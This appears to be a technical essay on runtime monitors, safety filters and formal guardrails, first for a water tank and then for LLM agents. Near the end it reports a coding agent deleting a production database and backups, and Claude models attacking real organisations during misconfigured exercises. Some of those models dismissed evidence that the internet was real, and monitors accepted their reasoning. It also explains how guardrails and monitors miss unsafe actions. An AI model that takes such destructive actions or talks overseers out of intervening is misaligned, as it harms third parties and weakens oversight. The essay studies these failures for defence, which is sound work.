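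Thus, 1,000 steps contain between 183 and 217 misses. But with the inlet open, the tank's level needs only 21 steps to rise from 5.9 to above 10, and all 21 could be among the misses. An invariance proof requires the step condition to hold at every step, so a single miss can invalidate its induction. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but they bound the share of misses only under a further smoothness assumption. Even then, they apply to an average over several steps. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much prediction error this kind of long-run constraint adds.

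An infinite radius would also make the filter useless, because the ball would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius, which can cause additional misses. In the vase simulation, they chose the cap from 100 recorded trajectories so that, with at least 95% probability, the error in a new run exceeds it on at most 10% of steps. The combined limit is 30% plus 17/T. For the real arm, they used looser settings that give a limit of 45% plus 17/T with 75% probability, or about 56% for a ten-second run of 150 steps.

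The cap also reintroduces the exchangeability assumption. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's recovery actions can violate it. A slippery region absent from the recordings would also violate it, so the combined bound may not hold in the situations the filter is meant to handle.

A step can be unsafe even when the error is within the radius, because the learned safety value may be too high everywhere in the ball, or the search for its lowest point may miss it. Huriot and colleagues prove a similar bound, which they describe as a soft guarantee, on how often the learned value at the next step falls below its predicted lower limit. Both bounds concern errors that the program can calculate from its own latent states.

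### When a backup action can still help

A bad command is easier to correct than a bad prediction, because a controller monitor can replace the command before it reaches the pump, while an unexpected inflow shows up only after the water has entered. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system can recover from such a violation if the backup action starts as soon as the violation does. In practice, the monitor detects the violation only at the next measurement, so the system needs enough margin to stay safe until then. Their prediction monitor provides this margin only if someone can bound how far reality may deviate from the model.

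When the second inlet opens, the tank's level is below 6.5 at the first alarm. The ordinary pump cannot stop the rise, but a backup pump can if it removes 1.2 per step, as the repaired tank's does. The level can rise by up to 0.5 per step until the backup pump starts, so the pump has to start within seven steps of the alarm.

This calculation assumes the inlet adds 0.7. The alarm shows the range of ±0.3 is wrong, but it does not establish a new range. If the inlet added 1.4, the level could rise by 0.5 per step with the backup pump running. If the alarm came from a crack that drains the tank, pumping out more water would empty it sooner.

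Once the sensor jams, no backup action is safe for long without another way to read the level. If two tanks start at the same level and receive the same pump commands, but one has a disturbance of +0.3 at every step and the other −0.3, their levels differ by 10.2 after 17 steps. By then at least one has left the range from 0 to 10, whatever the commands were. A person or a second sensor has to measure the level before then.

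Some proofs make such conditions explicit. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) requires engineers to show in advance that the backup is safe from every state in which the system may switch to it. Its theorem also assumes that switching takes no time, which would not be true of a pump that has to start up. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) bounds the probability of a safety violation by η plus the sum of the αₜ, where η is the chance that the design-time certificate, which covers the backup, does not hold, and αₜ is the chance of letting a dangerous action through at step t. Better monitoring can reduce the αₜ, but it does not reduce η, which includes any doubt about the backup.

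The backup policy is often the weakest part of the safety argument for latent safety filters. Seo and colleagues train theirs entirely on futures that the world model predicts. If predicted states drift back to familiar regions, as Berger and colleagues observed, a manoeuvre that would crash a real robot can appear to end safely. Huriot and colleagues state that their method does not certify the backup policy, and only determines when to switch to the safest policy found using the model.

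Cao and Bansal's filter has the same dependence. When the prediction error rises, which is evidence that the world model is wrong, the filter hands control to a policy trained in that model. A car moving 1.5 times as fast as in training, with the same maximum turn rate, has a turning circle with 1.5 times the radius, so if it needed 1 metre to turn away from a wall in training, it now needs 1.5 metres. The larger ball made the filter intervene early enough in the slippery region, but nothing guarantees that the ball's radius will match the extra distance a car needs.

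A backup is more convincing if it depends on different assumptions from the system it backs up. An overflow pipe near the top of the tank works without the level sensor or the agent's abstract state, as long as it is wide enough and unblocked. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another approach, in which the equations, the control program and the safety proof change together. The new equations may also be wrong, so they need a monitor too.

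### Mismatches that leave no trace

All these responses depend on an alarm, and some failures do not trigger one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor cannot check every verifiable property, because what it can check depends on which variables are observable and how much history it keeps. The second inlet, the jammed sensor and the slippery region are all detectable because they produce observations that the model rules out or predicts badly.

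A faulty sensor can also produce readings that look normal. Suppose the level sensor reads a further 0.1 too low at every step, and the real disturbance stays between −0.2 and +0.3. The readings then look like those of a tank with a working sensor and a disturbance between −0.3 and +0.2. The agent keeps the readings in [4,6) while the true level climbs, and the tank overflows by about the 60th step. No monitor that uses only the readings and the pump commands can detect this, however much history it keeps. The self-heating vessel whose encoder dropped the temperature is an even harder case, because its prediction error stays at zero.

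The tank monitor also checks steps, not labels. It raises no alarm when the level rises from 4.9 to 5.7 and water runs through the outlet into the neighbour's cellar, because the disturbance is only 0.3.

Another sensor can reveal some of these failures. A float switch at level 9 would expose the drifting sensor, because it would trip while the reading was still below 6. Catching the flood as it begins would require a water detector in the cellar, which people would be unlikely to install unless they already suspected the outlet.

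## Mapping the situations of software agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next action, such as editing a file, sending an email or running a command on a server. Its real state includes every file, account and machine that its actions can affect, and whatever other people and programs are doing to them. Nobody can write equations for all of this, so many safety tools for these agents describe a situation with a short list of true-or-false facts, such as "the user is authenticated" or "personal data has left the company".

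Computer scientists call such facts predicates. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. With n predicates φ₁, …, φₙ, the abstract state of a real state v is the list (φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v)), where each entry is 0 or 1. Ten predicates give at most 1,024 abstract states, few enough for a program to check them all. Each fiber contains every real state with the same ten values.

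In this formula, each predicate is a function of the real state, but a safety tool never has the whole real state. It infers the facts from a log of the agent's tool calls and the replies. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) points out that the log may not contain enough information to decide, for example, whether the agent may modify a customer's order. The paper's system, Agent-C, therefore lets a rule refer to the tool's current state, and fetches that state while the agent is generating the call.

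### A database called "test-orders"

Suppose a company uses an agent to delete databases that its programmers no longer need. The abstract model has two facts:

- T: the chosen target is a test database.
- G: production data, which customers depend on, is gone.

The policy permits deletion only when T is true. In the model, deleting a test database does not change G, so if G is false at the start, it stays false. The abstract states in which G is false therefore form an invariant set.

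The software sets T to true when the target's name begins with "test-". An engineer trying out a new report creates the alias "test-orders", a second name for the production database that holds all orders. The agent mistakes it for an unused test database and deletes it, along with all the orders.

The alias put a production database into the fiber of "T true, G false". Which soundness condition fails depends on how the software computes G. If G describes the actual data, the step condition fails, because the deletion makes G true and the model does not list that outcome. If the software computes G by searching the log for deletions of names without the prefix, G stays false after the orders are deleted, and a monitor that reads the same log would raise no alarm. An unsafe real state then matches an abstract state labeled "safe", so the label condition fails.

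Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where programmers test changes. It deleted the production database and its backups in a single call to the company's infrastructure provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. It was true that the task was in staging, but that did not limit what a call could delete.

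### Three repairs

The company with the alias could have its software check the server's verified identity instead of its name. The server proves cryptographically which machine it is, and the software looks it up in a register of test servers. The production server has the same identity under every alias, so T is false for "test-orders". The mapping now depends on the register, so if a team moves live orders onto a registered test server during an outage, T is true and the agent may delete them.

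The lookup can also fail if a server does not reply or is missing from the register. A true-or-false fact cannot represent this, so the programmer has to choose a default. Treating "unknown" as production is an over-approximation that blocks some permitted deletions. If lookups fail for 6 of 40 test databases, the agent leaves those 6 in place. This rule would not have saved the orders if the software had still relied on names, because "test-orders" has the prefix and the result would not have been "unknown".

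Even a correct answer can go out of date. Suppose the software verifies that the alias "test-reports" leads to a test server, an engineer points it at production a second later, and the agent then deletes whatever it leads to. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for LLM agents as a change to the environment between the step that reads a state and the step that acts on it. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same problem affects ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

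The remedy is to make the check and the deletion a single operation. For example, the deletion request can include the identity that the software verified, so that any other server rejects it. A lock on the alias would also work, provided every program that can change the alias respects it. The table adds the repairs one at a time, for targets whose names all begin with "test-".

| Situation | Name only | Verified identity | "Unknown" also counts as production | Check and deletion also form one operation |
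|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alias leads to production | Deletes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A production server does not prove its identity | Deletes | Depends on the default | Refuses | Refuses |
| The alias moves to production after the check | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Refuses |
| Live data is on a registered test server | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

All three repairs leave the last case open, because a server's identity is only evidence about what matters, which is whether anyone depends on the data. Keeping a recoverable copy for 30 days would help in every row without relying on T. But the copy has to be out of the agent's reach. At PocketOS the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one call removed both.

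### Proofs that cover every action

Predicting what an LLM will do is difficult, so some researchers prove safety for every action it could take. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this for the framework, the ordinary software that receives the AI's chosen action and carries it out. They model the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any value of the type "Action". The proof must hold for all such values.

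The proof relates a short specification to a detailed model of the framework. It has three parts:

- The starting states of the two match.
- Whenever the detailed model takes a step, the specification can take a matching step with the same action.
- If the specification's step obeys the safety policy, so does the matching step of the detailed model.

These parts serve the same purpose as the start, step and label conditions, and safety again follows by induction. The proof makes no assumption about how the AI chooses actions, so retraining the AI or making it more capable does not require a new proof.

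Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with an interface of four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and call only approved tools, and it limits the number of steps. An automated pipeline of LLMs wrote the specifications and proofs for two agent programs, in four runs in total. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program.

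The guarantee extends to the real system only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface, an assumption called effect exclusivity. A direct Python call that opens a network connection is outside the model, as is whatever an approved tool does internally. If "delete test database" were on the approved list, Dafny could prove that the agent called only approved tools, but the proof would not cover which database the alias "test-orders" points to.

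In one of their experiments, a proof succeeded because the abstract state was empty. The LLMs filled in a fixed template whose fields did not fit the second program, a document-retrieval agent. When the LLM that derived the safety property could see the program's code, the pipeline left the relevant field blank. A rule of the form "every recorded item is permitted" is true when nothing is recorded, so Dafny accepted the proof. The specification also passed three automated quality checks, two of which test whether deliberately damaged proofs fail. When the LLM could not see the code, the pipeline used the template's fields as stand-ins for the program's own, so there was something for the rule to apply to. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each field can receive data.

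In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim a broader-sounding theorem that no state violating the security rules is reachable, even if the LLM is an adversary that knows all the rules. Their guardrail requires the agent to submit each action in a fixed format. A solver then checks whether the current abstract state, the action and the rules are consistent with one another, and the guardrail blocks the action if they are not.

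In the first test, an agent tries to exceed a daily transfer limit of 500. The abstract state consists of the total sent so far, the limit and the agent's privilege level. If the agent splits 600 into three transfers of 200, the guardrail blocks the third because the total would exceed 500. A filter that checks each transfer separately would let all three through. With five LLMs as the agent, the guardrail classified every sequence of actions correctly, whereas an LLM judge got between 43% and 100% right, depending on the model. A sixth LLM produced no valid runs. The solver took an average of 0.44 milliseconds per decision.

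The theorem's main premise is that an action, when carried out, does what its formal version describes and has no unmodelled side effects. This amounts to assuming the step condition. Wu and colleagues call their abstract state "deliberately lossy but sufficient for preserving all safety-critical properties", but do not prove that it is sufficient. They acknowledge that the solver can rule out only violations of the rules people have written, not all unsafe behaviour.

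The solver checks whether an outcome exists that obeys the rules. This is enough when each action has exactly one outcome, as their model assumes. But suppose the agent has sent 498 and now sends 1 more, and the bank charges a fee of between 0 and 5. The new total is between 499 and 504. The solver would approve the transfer because a safe outcome exists, although the real total may exceed the limit. The guardrail would need to check whether any unsafe outcome exists, so that it approves a transfer only if every outcome is safe. A tank with a noisy sensor requires the same change.

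In the second test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It read the data in round 6, and the guardrail marked the session as tainted and refused to let it switch to the public network. The state records the session's network, taint and privilege level, but not the contents of shared files. If the tainted session could save the data to an internal folder, an untainted session might read the file and move the data to the internet, unless someone had labelled the file confidential.

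### Facts that a language model supplies

Containment verification and the guardrail both require actions in a strict format, but much of what an agent handles is ordinary text. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to turn a request such as "the agent cannot email people outside the company" into a policy function in Python, together with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. After a round of questions to the user and some automated tests, the program verifier Nagini proves that the function meets those conditions.

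At run time, another LLM call reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the function's arguments. This step is the state mapping, and Nagini's proof does not cover it. For the database agent, Nagini could prove that a function refuses deletion whenever "is_test" is false. But the agent could still delete the orders if the LLM set "is_test" to true because of the name "test-orders".

An example in the prompt that Miculicich and colleagues wrote for VeriGuard shows how this can go wrong. The input text is a request to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name. The sample answer lists an address for both, although the text contains none for the second. A policy about outside recipients would then check an address that the LLM had guessed. Even if both addresses were right, the arguments would not show whether a recipient's mailbox automatically forwards everything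 to a private account.

On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against four kinds of attack, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero with each of four LLMs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under attack, compared with 42.1% without a defence. Formal verification was probably not the reason the attacks failed. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. A simpler guardrail, which asks an LLM whether an action complies with the policy, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks.

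On a second benchmark, whose rules bar certain users from certain web activities, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of violations. VeriGuard's process includes verifying the policy, so it missed the other 1% either because the policy did not express the intended rule or because the LLM supplied wrong arguments.

Both errors are plausible because an LLM also translates the user's request into formal conditions. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) found that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Miculicich and colleagues say that the soundness of their verification depends on the user checking the conditions by hand.

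### Probabilities learned from traces

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe but proves nothing about individual actions. It records runs of the agent, converts each run into a sequence of abstract states, and counts the transitions between them. From these counts it builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. At run time, ProbGuard intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

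In an example with a household robot, 31 of 184 recorded transitions (16.8%) from the state "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on". To allow for transitions not yet observed, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of each transition that experts consider possible. With four possible transitions, one that never occurred in the 184 would get a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. A transition that the experts have ruled out gets zero. For the database agent, they might well rule out losing production data by deleting a test database, and the recorded runs would not contradict them until someone created an alias.

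Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent. The agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs without a monitor and completed 59.4% of its tasks.

| Response when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent and let it continue | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.3, with no false alarms in the safe runs tested. The false alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 0.5.

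They prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimate is probably close to the true probability. For the household agent, they need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They used 30 per task because they were testing whether the monitor was useful in practice, not trying to certify it. Even a margin of 10 percentage points would be far too coarse for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

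Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also state that the bound does not cover errors from an inadequate abstraction, and their example shows how these can arise. A robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. The abstract state records only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time is up. A robot that has been away for 1 minute therefore shares an abstract state with one that has been away for 9, although the second is much closer to a violation. No single transition probability is right for both, and using more runs to estimate it does not fix this. The state also leaves out what is on the stove. A pan of oil can catch fire in less than 10 minutes, and ProbGuard would count that run as safe.

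Dantas and colleagues found no method that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the intended meaning, and left the agent useful. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty of evidence, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. An older field has better evidence about where verified software fails.

### Where verified distributed systems failed

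In a distributed system, several servers cooperate, often keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

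Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months for bugs in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so verification seems to have worked well where the developers applied it. Eleven of the 16 bugs found elsewhere involved the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

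Many of the shim-layer bugs came from a false belief about what the surroundings can do:

- A Verdi server assumed that one call to the operating system returns a client's whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server.
- Chapar's servers assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can deliver the same message twice. A duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data.
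- When a Verdi server restarted and could not open its saved data, it concluded that no saved data existed. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make it answer as if earlier operations had never happened.

In the last of these, the server took a failed check as a definite answer, specifically the less cautious one, which is the opposite of treating "unknown" as production.

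A specification can also leave out a fact that users care about, such as whether a payment went through twice. IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider exactly-once behaviour part of the property they had set out to prove.

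The study covers only three research prototypes and, because it focused on their code and specifications, may have missed problems elsewhere. Still, it suggests where to look for bugs. The parts that contained them typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a set of tests aimed mainly at these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

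This is harder for agents because their surroundings are less well defined. Programmers can look up whether a network protocol may duplicate messages, but no manual lists everything a command might do to a company's accounts. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces, and warn that if a framework lets the agent run arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever limits those commands.

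### Simulations connected to the internet

An error in a single fact can affect every action an agent takes, especially if the agent wrongly believes that nothing in its environment is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The incidents involved no formal certificate, but they show what can happen when an environment is mislabelled.

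All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access. A misconfiguration had given it access, so an attack that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real organisations.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched that of the fictional target. This resembles the error with "test-orders", since the model inferred authorisation from a matching name. When Anthropic replayed parts of the record with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

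The wrong label was only part of the cause. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a full replica. It eventually realised this was wrong and stopped, but in most replays it continued. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and in replays it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. An agent trying to finish a task may therefore be unreliable about facts that would require it to stop.

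A monitor that relies on the agent for this fact has the same problem. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and concluded that no real harm was occurring. VeriGuard could be similarly vulnerable, because its LLM fills in the policy's arguments from text that includes the agent's output.

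The repairs for the database apply here too. Before an exercise, the operators can test from inside the environment whether an outside server replies, and treat any unexplained reply as coming from the real internet. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the configuration could change long after a single test at the start. It is safer to use controls outside the environment to block all traffic leaving it, because this makes the label true whatever the agent believes. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated in this way, as everyone involved had intended.
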